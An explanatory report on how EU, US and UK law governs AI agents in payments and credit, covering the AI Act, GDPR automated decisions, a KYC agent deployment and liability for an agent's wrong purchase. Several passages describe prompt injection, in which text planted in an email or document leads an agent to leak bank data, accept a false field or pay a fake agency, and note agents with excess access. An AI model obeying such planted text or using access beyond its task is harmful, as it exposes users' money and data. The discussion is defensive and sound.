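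The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system makes or helps make decisions about people, deployers must tell those people that it is being used.

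Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Banks must keep them with the records that financial law already requires, and they satisfy the monitoring duty by following the financial rules on internal governance. Following those rules does not by itself satisfy the duty to appoint competent overseers.

### Which financial agents are high-risk

Annex III of the Act contains an exhaustive list of high-risk uses. The entry that matters most for payments covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply it:

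| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a person who applies for a consumer loan | Yes | The score can determine access to money |
| Assesses a company's creditworthiness | No | The entry covers only natural persons |
| Detects fraud, including forged identity documents | No | The entry has an exception for financial fraud |
| Looks for money laundering | Usually not | It becomes high-risk if it also assesses creditworthiness |
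| Finds and buys shoes for a consumer | No | Annex III doesn't list shopping or ordinary payments |

The fraud exception applies only if detecting fraud is the system's main purpose. A lender couldn't use it for a general credit-scoring system that also flags a few suspicious applications.

A shopping agent can become high-risk if it starts to assess credit. Suppose a user has €250 and wants a €400 suitcase. Helping to fill in a lender's application form does not make the agent high-risk. Working out whether the user could repay an overdraft and then arranging one probably does, because the draft guidelines count payment services with such credit as essential services. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid this classification, since the Commission would assess linked agents as a single system.

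Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk category. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but not if they profile people, and scoring a person's finances is a form of profiling.

Articles 12, 14 and 26 therefore don't apply to an ordinary shopping agent. The provider has lighter duties, such as telling users that they are dealing with an AI system. The consumer has none, because the Act exempts purely personal use from the deployer's duties. So the Act requires training for an employee who reviews loan scores but not for a consumer who approves an agent's purchases. Training every shopper would be impractical, but as a result the Act's most detailed rules on supervision don't cover the most widely used payment agents.

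The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

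The amended Act also treats existing systems leniently. If a private lender starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to that system only after a significant change in its design, which may give some lenders a reason to keep an old system. The draft classification guidelines could still change. They have no formal timetable for adoption and will not be binding even in final form, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out.

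### Decisions without a person under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

1. The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the company.
2. EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights.
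3. The person has given explicit consent.

Under the first and third exceptions, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and demand that somebody at the company intervene. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, notes that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. A company therefore has to comply even if nobody complains.

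#### The SCHUFA case

That reading comes from the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

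The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), this depended on the factual finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its method, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know the method.

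The ruling matters for agents because they often rely on scores from other companies. Article 22 may apply to a supplier that rates customers or transactions, as well as to the bank.

#### When a person's involvement counts

A decision remains subject to Article 22 if a person merely passes on the computer's answer. In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it hadn't shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

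How often reviewers disagree with the system can be a misleading measure of how well they review. Suppose a system recommends refusing 100 applicants and is wrong about 5. A perfect reviewer would overturn those 5 refusals and confirm the other 95, thus agreeing with the system "in almost all cases", just as the lender agreed with SCHUFA. A careless reviewer who overturned 5 refusals at random would have the same rate of disagreement. To tell the two apart, the bank has to check which refusals each reviewer overturned and why.

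The GDPR also gives companies a reason to overstate their reviewers' involvement, because Article 22 does not apply to decisions with genuine human involvement. The AI Act does not create the same incentive for credit-scoring systems, which remain high-risk regardless of who reviews their output.

#### A refused payment

Suppose a bank's fraud software refuses the agent's 115-euro payment for running shoes. The decision is fully automated, but it probably doesn't affect the user significantly enough for Article 22, since the user can pay another way or buy the shoes later. A refused rent payment that leads to eviction proceedings would be significant enough, and a block on the whole account might be.

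Agents could make such blocks more common. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that many fraud systems flag payment requests made in quick succession, which is normal behaviour for an agent. If a block did fall under Article 22, the bank could argue that its contract or the law on fraud monitoring permits automated refusals. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which legislation may authorise such refusals. But a right to human review afterwards is of little help to a user who needed the payment urgently.

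The agent's decision to buy the shoes may also fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, because it commits the user to a contract. If the user approves the final cart, the decision isn't solely automated. If the agent buys the shoes while the user is asleep, its provider may need to rely on a contract or on explicit consent. The user could then ask someone at the provider to review the purchase, although Article 22 doesn't oblige the shop to take the shoes back.

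#### A refused account

A bank's refusal to open an account seriously affects the applicant, because it is hard to receive a salary or rent a flat without one. If a supplier's software examines an applicant's passport and gives a risk score, and the bank rejects everyone above a threshold, Article 22 of the GDPR would very probably apply. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the supplier's score could itself be the decision. The bank would have to show that one of the exceptions applies.

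Whether an employee who reviews each rejection is making a decision depends on what they can see and do. They are making one if they open the passport image, notice that the software has misread a name and can approve the account, but not if they see only "high risk" and a "confirm" button. Article 14 of the AI Act wouldn't normally help this applicant, because software that checks identity without assessing creditworthiness isn't high-risk under the Act.

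Anti-money-laundering law will become more specific on 10 July 2027, when Regulation 2024/1624 starts to apply. A bank that uses AI in deciding whether to accept a customer will have to subject the decision to "meaningful human intervention", and the customer will be able to obtain an explanation and challenge the decision. For identity checks, this rule may matter more than the AI Act.

### An agent that reads mail, calendar and bank data

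An agent chooses better when it knows more about the user, but the GDPR limits what companies may collect. Two of its principles are directly relevant to agents: data minimisation, which AP2 supports by splitting its mandates, and purpose limitation, which requires a company to specify why it processes personal data and forbids reusing the data in a way incompatible with that purpose.

Take a user in Europe who wants a suitcase for an upcoming flight, for at most €250:

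| Source | Enough for this purchase | What full access also reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | The booking, with the airline's size limit | Medical letters and other people's messages |
| Calendar | The date of departure | Meetings, doctor's appointments and colleagues' names |
| Bank account | Whether €250 is available | Months of spending, including any trade union dues |

A well-designed agent would search the mailbox only for the booking and get only a yes or no from the bank. Many agents have broader access because connecting a whole mailbox is easier than filtering it. A provider that collects a year of bank statements to buy one suitcase has collected too much, however well it encrypts them. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health and union membership. The people who wrote to the user also never agreed to let an agent read their messages.

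The most detailed official guidance is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. It is for organisations that use agents and excludes household use. It focuses particularly on memory. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, an organisation should have clear rules on what an agent stores, why and for how long. Keeping data "just in case" or using one agent's memory for several purposes can conflict with data protection principles. For example, if an agent remembers a user's flight and later uses that information to advertise travel insurance, the purpose has changed.

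The law firm Osborne Clarke argues that a company that can't reconstruct where data has travelled will struggle to show that it respected data minimisation. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests recording the agent's inputs and outputs, the payment instruction and the time of each step. But a log that copied the user's whole mailbox would itself store more personal data than necessary. It would be better to record that the agent read one booking confirmation and store a reference to the message.

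#### Approval as a data protection measure

The AEPD also recommends a "rule of 2". In Meta's 2025 version, an unsupervised agent may combine at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted content, accessing private data, and taking actions that affect the outside world. An agent that reads mail and shop pages, sees bank data and makes payments has all three. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* lists human approval before automatic actions as one possible constraint.

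Requiring approval for each action helps address the risk that text planted in an email makes the agent leak data or pay a stranger, which is a good reason to require it. But approving only payments wouldn't protect the data, because a manipulated agent could send a bank statement to an attacker while searching for suitcases, before the user sees any payment request. The agent would therefore need approval to send data as well.

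#### Who is responsible

The controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must comply with these principles and be able to prove it. People who use an agent for purely personal purposes are exempt. The agent's provider will usually be the controller for what the agent does with users' mail and bank data, while the bank and the shop are controllers for their own records.

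When a company uses an agent to buy supplies, the company is normally the controller and the agent's provider is its processor, which handles data on the company's instructions. Freshfields notes that a processor that acts outside its authority may become a controller and take on primary liability. The line between the two roles is harder to draw when an agent consults another service without being instructed to.

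According to Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), one of the threats that organisations create themselves is shifting all responsibility to the user or to human supervision. A provider that gave its agent access to a user's whole mailbox can't answer a complaint about that access by showing that the user approved the purchase of a suitcase.

### Does a duty to appoint an overseer work?

Supporters of mandatory oversight argue that some errors remain after a company has tested its system. Article 14 of the AI Act is aimed particularly at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. A person can notice that an applicant's income is low because of parental leave, even if nobody designed the system to consider that. Apart from accuracy, supporters value oversight because it lets someone whom a bank has refused put their side to a person who can change the outcome. They also argue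 that without a legal duty, companies under pressure to cut costs would remove the reviewers first.

Critics reply that a company can appoint an overseer without getting effective oversight. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that over-reliance on AI, which the Act warns about, stems partly from the system's design and partly from the workplace, whereas the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of it. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it doesn't control how many cases the bank gives each employee. An employee who reviews 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, whether or not they know about automation bias.

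Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, goes further and proposes relying on institutions instead of individual overseers, as the essay *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes. Before using an AI system, an organisation would have to justify its use, evaluate it, and submit it to democratic review. Green developed the idea for government, but the financial supervisor could carry out the review for a bank.

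Defenders of the Act can answer that Article 26 requires human reviewers to have competence, training, authority and support, so appointing them in name only is not enough. A deployer that breaches the article risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A bank that gave its reviewers 72 seconds and no power to overturn a refusal would struggle to argue that they had the necessary authority and support.

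This answer works well against sham oversight, but less well when a conscientious, trained employee still trusts a wrong score, because the Act sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that overseers must catch. Experiments on reviewers' performance are therefore better evidence than a bank's training records. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act draw on research into automation bias. Such a standard could require lenders to insert known errors into their reviewers' work and record how many the reviewers find.

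## An identity-checking agent at work in US consumer credit

Before anyone can pay from an account, a financial firm has to establish who owns it. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that carries out these know-your-customer (KYC) checks for a US consumer credit product. The agents don't move money, but if they reject an applicant, the lender must be able to say why, and much of the system exists to make that possible.

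### From documents to a decision

An agent called the orchestrator directs four others in a fixed order. A typical case runs as follows:

1. Ordinary software extracts the required details from the applicant's documents and removes or replaces anything that identifies the person.
2. One agent verifies the identity document.
3. Another retrieves the applicant's data from a credit bureau.
4. Another checks which of the lender's policies on ACH payments apply. (ACH is a US network for bank transfers.)
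5. The last one decides whether the applicant needs extra verification.
6. The orchestrator combines the results and recommends passing the applicant, rejecting them or referring the case to a person. It also gives reasons.

Before adopting the agents, the lender used automated rules and manual review. It handled about 100 cases a day, and the median case took two to three days. The agents now finish about four in five cases the same day without a reviewer, apparently including some rejections. People review the remaining fifth within a week, so some of these applicants may wait longer than they would have before.

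The average time per case depends mostly on the share of cases referred to human reviewers. Suppose the automated part takes 0.1 days, and 20% of cases are referred for a review that takes four days on average. The average time is then 0.1 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.9 days. Halving the share of referred cases would reduce it to 0.5 days, while doubling the speed of the agents would reduce it to 0.85 days.

Guda and colleagues say that the system can handle more cases without more review staff, because only the cost and capacity of outside services limit how many it can process automatically. But this applies only to cases that need no human review. If a fifth of 1,000 daily cases still needed a person, reviewers would get 200 a day, twice the lender's entire former caseload.

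These results come from one deployment, described by the people who built it. The builders don't name the lender or give the total number of cases, and the lender's records are confidential. They report how fast the system is but not how many impostors it accepted, how many genuine applicants it rejected, or how often reviewers made mistakes. The system is probably faster than the old process, but there is no evidence on whether it checks identities better.

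In *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*, Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard (2025) describe a partly comparable Danish prototype. They built agents with a fintech start-up over eight weeks and tested them on 816,227 public trades in digital collectibles. They also concluded that fixed checks should run before the language model and that detailed logs were the quickest way to improve the design. The similar conclusions of the two teams give the approach some support, but the Danish test used past trades instead of real applicants, so it can't confirm the time savings.

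### Keeping personal data from the model

The lender's old software applied fixed rules on systems the lender controlled. The new system also needs a language model, which often runs on another company's servers, possibly in another country. The lender therefore never sends customers' documents to the model.

Instead, software inside the lender's controlled environment extracts only the fields needed for the decision. A second program, the redaction proxy, deletes personal details or replaces them with placeholders. For an applicant called Maria Lopez, the model might receive "Applicant 4821, document valid, address matches, credit score 735". The table that connects 4821 to Maria Lopez never leaves the lender's environment.

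Where these programs run also matters. If the redaction proxy ran outside the permitted environment, unredacted data would have to leave that environment to reach it. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main US law on financial firms' customer data, requires the lender to protect the data and oversee the companies that handle it, but doesn't require the data to stay in one country. For people in the EU, the GDPR adds rules on transfers abroad.

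Redaction also reduces the risk of prompt injection, because text hidden in a bank statement never reaches the model. Removing free text should stop long instructions, but an attacker could still put a short false entry, such as an invented employer, in a field that does reach the model.

The drawback is that the model receives less information. Suppose an applicant's passport and application have different surnames, and a marriage certificate explains why. If the software has no field for marriage certificates, the model can't resolve the difference. Such cases are part of the fifth that people review.

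### Five controls on every case

Guda and colleagues derive five controls from the deployment and set them out as algorithms that other firms could use:

- **Case number:** every tool call, policy lookup, model call and decision has the same case number in the log.
- **Limited access:** an agent can use only the tools that its role in the task requires. Security engineers call this least privilege.
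- **Current policy:** the agents apply only policies that are approved and in force.
- **Redaction:** the model receives no raw documents or personal details.
- **Reconstruction:** somebody who has only the case number can rebuild the whole basis for the decision.

The algorithm for the current policy shows how such a control works in practice:

1. Search the policy store for versions that cover this product and place.
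2. Discard any version that a person hasn't approved.
3. Discard any version that hasn't taken effect yet or has expired.
4. If nothing is left, log the problem and send the case to a person.
5. Otherwise, choose the highest version number.
6. Check the policy's hash, and send the case to a person if it doesn't match the stored value.
7. Log the version under the case number and use it.

These steps don't use a language model, so a manipulated agent can't make the software apply a more lenient policy. They do rely on the approvals and dates being correct, which later turned out to be a weakness.

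### Rebuilding a decision from its case number

The reconstruction control is a program that runs before the lender records a decision. It collects all the log entries for the case and checks them in order. Each entry has a sequence number, so the program can detect a missing entry, such as number 3 in a log that contains entries 1, 2 and 4. It returns "complete", "incomplete" or "failed", and any result other than "complete" sends the case to a person.

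Guda and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the program returns "complete" exactly when the case satisfies all five controls. The proof starts with tool calls. A tool runs only after the software has checked the agent's permission, the data it would send and the policy it relies on, so a record of a finished tool call shows that all three checks passed. The rest of the proof matches the program's tests to the controls.

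The proof depends on five assumptions:

- **No way around the checks:** every tool call and model call goes through them. If a developer writes a script that contacts the credit bureau directly, the log won't show it. Guda and colleagues consider this the most likely failure in practice.
- **Sufficient detail:** the log records every fact that the program tests.
- **Correct inputs:** permissions, policy approvals and the software that detects personal data are all right.
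- **Correct location:** extraction and redaction happen inside the permitted environment.
- **A secure log:** nobody can delete or rewrite entries without leaving a trace. The published sample software chains the entries together with hashes to reveal any change.

In the proof, "compliant" means that a case satisfies the five controls, not that it obeys the law. An impostor with a convincing forged passport could get an account, and the record would still be complete. The program also can't detect an agent that uses a permitted tool for the wrong purpose.

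Complete records help auditors find some cases of prompt injection, because an auditor can compare the reasons for a decision with those the policy allows. If planted text made the agents reject someone for a reason that isn't in the policy, the comparison would reveal it. But it wouldn't detect planted text that made a false address appear to match, because the decision would still follow the policy.

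An index of case numbers also reduces how much an auditor has to read. If each case produces 30 log entries, a lender with 100 cases a day will have about 5.5 million entries after five years, but an auditor reviewing one case needs to read only the 30 that belong to it.

### Three failures

#### An outdated policy

The lender's compliance team decided that applicants above a certain credit score no longer needed extra verification. An automated feed delivered the new policy to the agents' policy store, but a person had to approve it before the agents could use it. Until then, the agents kept applying the old policy and put applicants through needless checks. Internal audit discovered the problem, which neither the agents nor their monitoring software had detected.

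The algorithm above would make the same mistake. Suppose version 4 requires extra verification for everyone and version 5 exempts applicants with scores above 720. If nobody has approved version 5 yet, step 2 discards it. Version 4 is approved, has no expiry date and has the right hash, so the software selects it. The log would be complete and an auditor could reconstruct the decision exactly, even though it was based on the wrong policy.

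The approval step, meant to keep out bad policies, delayed a good one. Guda and colleagues give an inconsistent sequence of events, describing human approval both as a cause of the failure and as part of the later remedy. Either way, the lender accepts the delay in exchange for the control, although needless checks could expose it to complaints under US rules against unfair practices.

Guda and colleagues propose sending affected cases to human reviewers whenever a newer policy is waiting for approval. That would stop the agents from silently using the old policy, but it could create a lot of work. If a change affected 30 cases a day and approval took five days, reviewers could get 150 extra cases. It would probably be better to approve policies faster and use this remedy only when approval is late.

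#### Logs that didn't lead to a decision

The first version of the system logged its tool calls without case numbers. Engineers could use the logs to find software faults, but an auditor who started with a rejected applicant couldn't reliably find the documents and checks behind the rejection. Guda and colleagues report that internal audit found this problem too.

While adding case numbers to the log, the engineers found that the tools could not receive them, so they had to change and retest every tool. Internal audit could then reconstruct the tool calls for any case. Firms that plan to use agents for regulated work would save money by requiring tools to accept case numbers from the start.

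The earlier manual process had a similar weakness. Reviewers worked in several systems and wrote unstructured notes, so the lender could reconstruct the reasons for only some decisions. Once repaired, the agents' records were more consistent than those the reviewers had kept.

#### Applicants who could not enter

The lender required two-factor authentication through a mobile number and an email address. About one in nine legitimate applicants had only one of these, often because they had lost access to an old email account. The system couldn't process their applications, however creditworthy they were. The builders noticed this only once the system was in production and they saw who was applying.

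The headline figure of four in five cases resolved on the same day leaves out applicants who were unable to enter, because they never became cases. Out of 900 legitimate applicants, 100 would be unable to enter. The agents would resolve about 640 of the other 800 on the same day, which is 71 per cent of all 900.

The lender considered a separate route for these applicants but decided it would cost too much. It also judged that one contact channel wasn't secure enough. Human review doesn't help people who are excluded before they enter the system, because reviewers never see their cases. To find them, a lender has to count abandoned applications as well as wrong decisions.

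US law gives applicants without a working email address little protection. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and age, but not on this one. Regulation B, which implements the Act, also included an "effects test" until amendments removed it in July 2026. Under that test, a neutral requirement could be unlawful if it disproportionately excluded a protected group. State laws may still apply.

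### Agent accounts with too much access

An access review also found that the agents' service accounts, which are accounts for software instead of people, had far more permissions than any one task needed. An agent could use tools unrelated to the case it was working on. The review didn't find that any agent had misused this access.

The lender's access system was designed for employees, whose permissions follow from their job descriptions. It had no procedure for an agent that needs one tool for a few seconds. Engineers therefore gave the agents broad accounts, and reviewers later found permissions that no role could justify. In a regulated firm, such excess access counts as a control failure even if nothing goes wrong. It also makes prompt injection more dangerous, because a manipulated agent can do anything its account allows.

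Guda and colleagues argue that limiting access also lets a system handle more cases. In their formula, the number of cases per hour can't exceed the lowest value of R/d across all outside services, where R is the number of requests a service accepts per hour and d is the number each case needs. If a credit bureau accepts 600 requests an hour and each case needs two, the system can handle at most 300 cases an hour. If a faulty agent makes four requests per case, the maximum falls to 150.

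The formula is correct, but limiting which tools an agent can use doesn't stop it from calling a permitted tool too often. To prevent that, the lender would also need to limit the number of calls per case.

### The US rules behind the controls

| Rule | What it covers | Controls that help most | Does it bind this lender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit | Case number, current policy, reconstruction | Yes |
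| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Protection of customer data | Limited access, redaction | Yes |
| FINRA's 2026 guidance | Suggestions for supervising AI agents | Case number, limited access | Normally not |

#### Reasons for refusing credit

Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them they can ask for them. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In this deployment, the lender sent letters within a week to everyone it didn't approve.

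In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that lenders using AI couldn't pick reasons from a standard checklist if those reasons didn't match the real ones. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but Regulation B itself requires accurate reasons, and the 2026 amendments left that requirement unchanged.

The case number and reconstruction controls make accurate letters easier to write but don't guarantee them, because a language model can generate a plausible reason that had little influence on its answer. The log is stronger evidence of the reason for a decision when fixed rules are applied to recorded facts, such as an expired passport, than when the explanation comes from the model.

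#### Safeguards for customer data

The safeguards rules under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act require financial firms to control who can see customer data and to supervise their vendors. Giving a service account unnecessary access to credit files is hard to reconcile with the first requirement. Redaction reduces the risk from vendors, because the company running the model can't leak a name it never received. The lender's own store of documents and placeholders still needs encryption and strict access rules.

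#### FINRA's suggestions

FINRA, the body that oversees US securities brokers, included AI agents in its oversight report for 2026. FINRA's *GenAI* lists risks such as agents that exceed their authority and decisions that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions.

Guda and colleagues describe such restrictions as a "required supervisory consideration", but FINRA says only that firms "may wish to consider" these points. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA's later account of how brokers use agents, Ruppert adds that its observations create no new legal requirements. Brokers must still comply with FINRA's existing rules, including one that requires a reasonably designed system of supervision. A consumer lender that isn't a broker can use the list as a guide.

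### What bank regulators expect

US bank regulators issue guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a wrong or misused statistical model. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the 2011 version with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which "are not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing quickly.

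The guidance still covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It could therefore apply to the model that calculates an applicant's credit score but not to the agent that looks up the score and decides what to do with it.

The same footnote says that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for systems outside the guidance, such as agents. Regulators can also act if poor management of a model breaks the law or leads to unsafe practices. The exclusion has a limited effect, since SR 26-2 isn't enforceable even for the models it covers and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the supervisor of national banks, said that the regulators planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including agents.

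In November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for this kind of AI. The OCC calls such AI "super intelligence", the US administration's term for all AI. The OCC (2026) recommends judging an agent by the harm it could do rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may need more supervision than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a KYC agent that can reject applicants needs more supervision than one that only summarises their files.

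The OCC's framework distinguishes approving each action from monitoring actions live. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the choice between them may depend on the possible harm, whether the bank can reverse the action, and how many actions there are. Banks may also document which data and systems an agent can use and when a person must review its work. The law firm notes that none of this is an enforceable requirement, but it indicates what examiners may ask about.

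By July, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were questioning lenders about AI governance, vendors and kill switches during regular inspections, according to Tolomia (2026) in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus of every routine*. In September, state regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, gave their own examiners questions and risk categories for AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. A lender that isn't a bank may never face these examinations, but it still has to comply with Regulation B and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

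## Who answers for an agent's wrong payment in the UK and the US

Bank examiners want to know how a firm controls its agents, but a customer whose agent has bought the wrong thing mainly wants the money back. Suppose a user in London tells an agent to book a flight to Lisbon on Friday 14 May 2027 for up to £200. The agent buys a non-refundable £180 ticket for Saturday 15 May, which is useless because the user has to be in Lisbon on the Friday.

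An agent can buy the wrong airline ticket even though nobody has committed fraud, the airline has sold what the agent ordered, and the price is within the limit. Under British and American payment rules, users can get refunds for unauthorised payments far more readily than for mistaken ones, so a refund depends on exactly what the user authorised.

A US user whose agent books the wrong flight might not need payment law. Airlines there generally have to let customers cancel free of charge within 24 hours of booking, or hold the fare for 24 hours without payment, if departure is at least a week away. The UK has no such rule, and its 14-day right to cancel online purchases excludes passenger transport.

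### UK law: consent in the agreed form

The UK rules are in the Payment Services Regulations 2017, which put PSD2 into British law. Under regulation 67 (*Consent and withdrawal of consent*), as under PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with the payment service provider. If the payment was unauthorised, regulation 76 (*Payment service provider's liability for unauthorised payment transactions*) requires the provider to refund it.

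How this applies to the flight depends on how the agent paid:

- **The user approved the payment in the bank's app.** The screen showed the airline and £180, but probably not the date. The payment is authorised, and the user bears the loss.
- **The agent used saved card details, and the bank's contract doesn't mention agents.** The user can argue that they never consented in the agreed form. The bank can reply that the user broke the duty to keep their security details safe. If the user did so deliberately or through gross negligence, they bear the whole loss even though the payment was unauthorised.
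- **The bank's contract lets an agent pay within set limits.** The user has consented to payments within those limits, so the result depends on whether the limits include the date.

The law firm Pinsent Masons says it is unclear what would count as an unauthorised payment when a user has simply let an agent spend £100 a month. It suggests that regulators may split authorisation into stages, starting with the user's permission for the agent to act within specified limits.

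Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm's record of a discussion held in June, includes a case in which the user sets a maximum of £200 and the agent finds the product for £202. If the product were a flight and the bank had agreed to that maximum, a £202 ticket for the right date would fall outside the user's consent. The user could claim a refund for a flight they can take, but might have no claim for a £180 ticket for the wrong date. Banks can check a purchase's price far more easily than its purpose, so contracts are likely to define consent mainly by price.

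Paying by credit card would not give the buyer a claim against the card issuer under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, because the airline neither misrepresented anything nor broke the contract. Under that section, the issuer shares the seller's liability only for misrepresentation or breach of contract, and only on purchases costing more than £100 and up to £30,000.

The user may also have a claim against the agent's provider, because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires traders to perform services with reasonable care and skill. A court would have to decide whether an occasional wrong date shows a lack of care, and few people would sue over £180. They might not know whom to sue, either. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* warns that the AI provider, the wallet, the bank and the merchant may each describe themselves as a limited technical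 intermediary, so that every contract makes somebody else responsible.

### US debit cards: whether software counts as a person

Regulation E protects US consumers who pay electronically from a bank account, including by debit card. A consumer whose stolen card is used loses at most $50 if they report the theft within two business days of discovering it, and usually at most $500 if they report it later. A consumer who ignores a statement for more than 60 days can lose more. In a dispute, the bank has to prove that the payment was authorised.

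A payment is unauthorised under Regulation E only if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. But if the consumer "furnished" somebody with the card or code, that person's payments don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the permission has ended.

The official commentary applies this exclusion to a family member or co-worker who exceeds their authority. For example, if a man gives his sister his debit card to buy $200 of groceries and she buys a $900 television, he is liable to the bank for the full $900.

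Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and a computer program is neither. That leaves two main ways to classify the agent that booked the wrong flight:

1. The agent is a tool, like a web browser. The consumer therefore initiated the payment, and it can't be unauthorised.
2. The company that runs the agent is the person who initiated the payment. The consumer gave that company access to the account, so the exclusion applies as it did to the sister.

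The consumer bears the loss either way. American contract law supports the first reading. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in nearly every state, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents", meaning computer programs, even if no human reviewed the result.

A consumer would have a better case if an attacker had planted text that made the agent pay a fake travel agency. The commentary treats a payment as unauthorised if the person who initiated it obtained the card or code by fraud. But the attacker may never have obtained either, because the agent held both and made the payment itself. A court would have to decide whether deceiving the agent counts as obtaining the card or code by fraud.

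Consumers can limit further losses by telling the bank that the agent no longer has permission to pay. Payments the agent makes after that should count as unauthorised, so checking its purchases promptly helps consumers legally.

### US credit cards and card-scheme disputes

US law caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone is allowed to use the card.

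US courts have applied the doctrine of apparent authority to people who went beyond their instructions. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had let a pilot use its fuel card for certain flights. He charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights, and a federal appeals court held the company liable because it had given him apparent authority.

An airline that receives a verified agent token has good reason to believe that the agent is authorised to buy a ticket, so better identification of agents could weaken a cardholder's claim. Consent records of the kind EMVCo proposes might strengthen the claim if the airline could see that the user had approved only a Friday flight.

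The card networks have their own dispute rules, which apply through contracts between banks and merchants. The issuer asks the merchant's bank to return the money, the merchant can answer with evidence, and the network decides the dispute if the two sides can't agree. Common grounds include fraud, processing errors, and goods or services that never arrived or didn't match their description, none of which covers the Saturday ticket.

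The cardholder might still win if the airline did not disclose before the sale that the ticket was non-refundable. The airline will usually have told the agent, but it is an open question whether that counts as telling the cardholder. The card networks could settle this in their own rules long before any legislature does.

The result can be very different if the agent pays a fake travel agency:

| Rules | Saturday ticket from a real airline | No ticket from a fake agency |
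|---|---|---|
| UK payment regulations | User bears the loss if the payment was within the agreed consent | Disputed, with a better claim if the agency wasn't an approved payee |
| Regulation E | User probably bears the loss | Disputed, because the agent made the payment |
| US credit card law | User probably bears the loss | Good claim that the service never arrived |
| Card-scheme dispute | User usually loses | Good claim that the service never arrived |

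So the user has the weakest protection where the agent has simply made a mistake.

### The UK debate about agents that act alone

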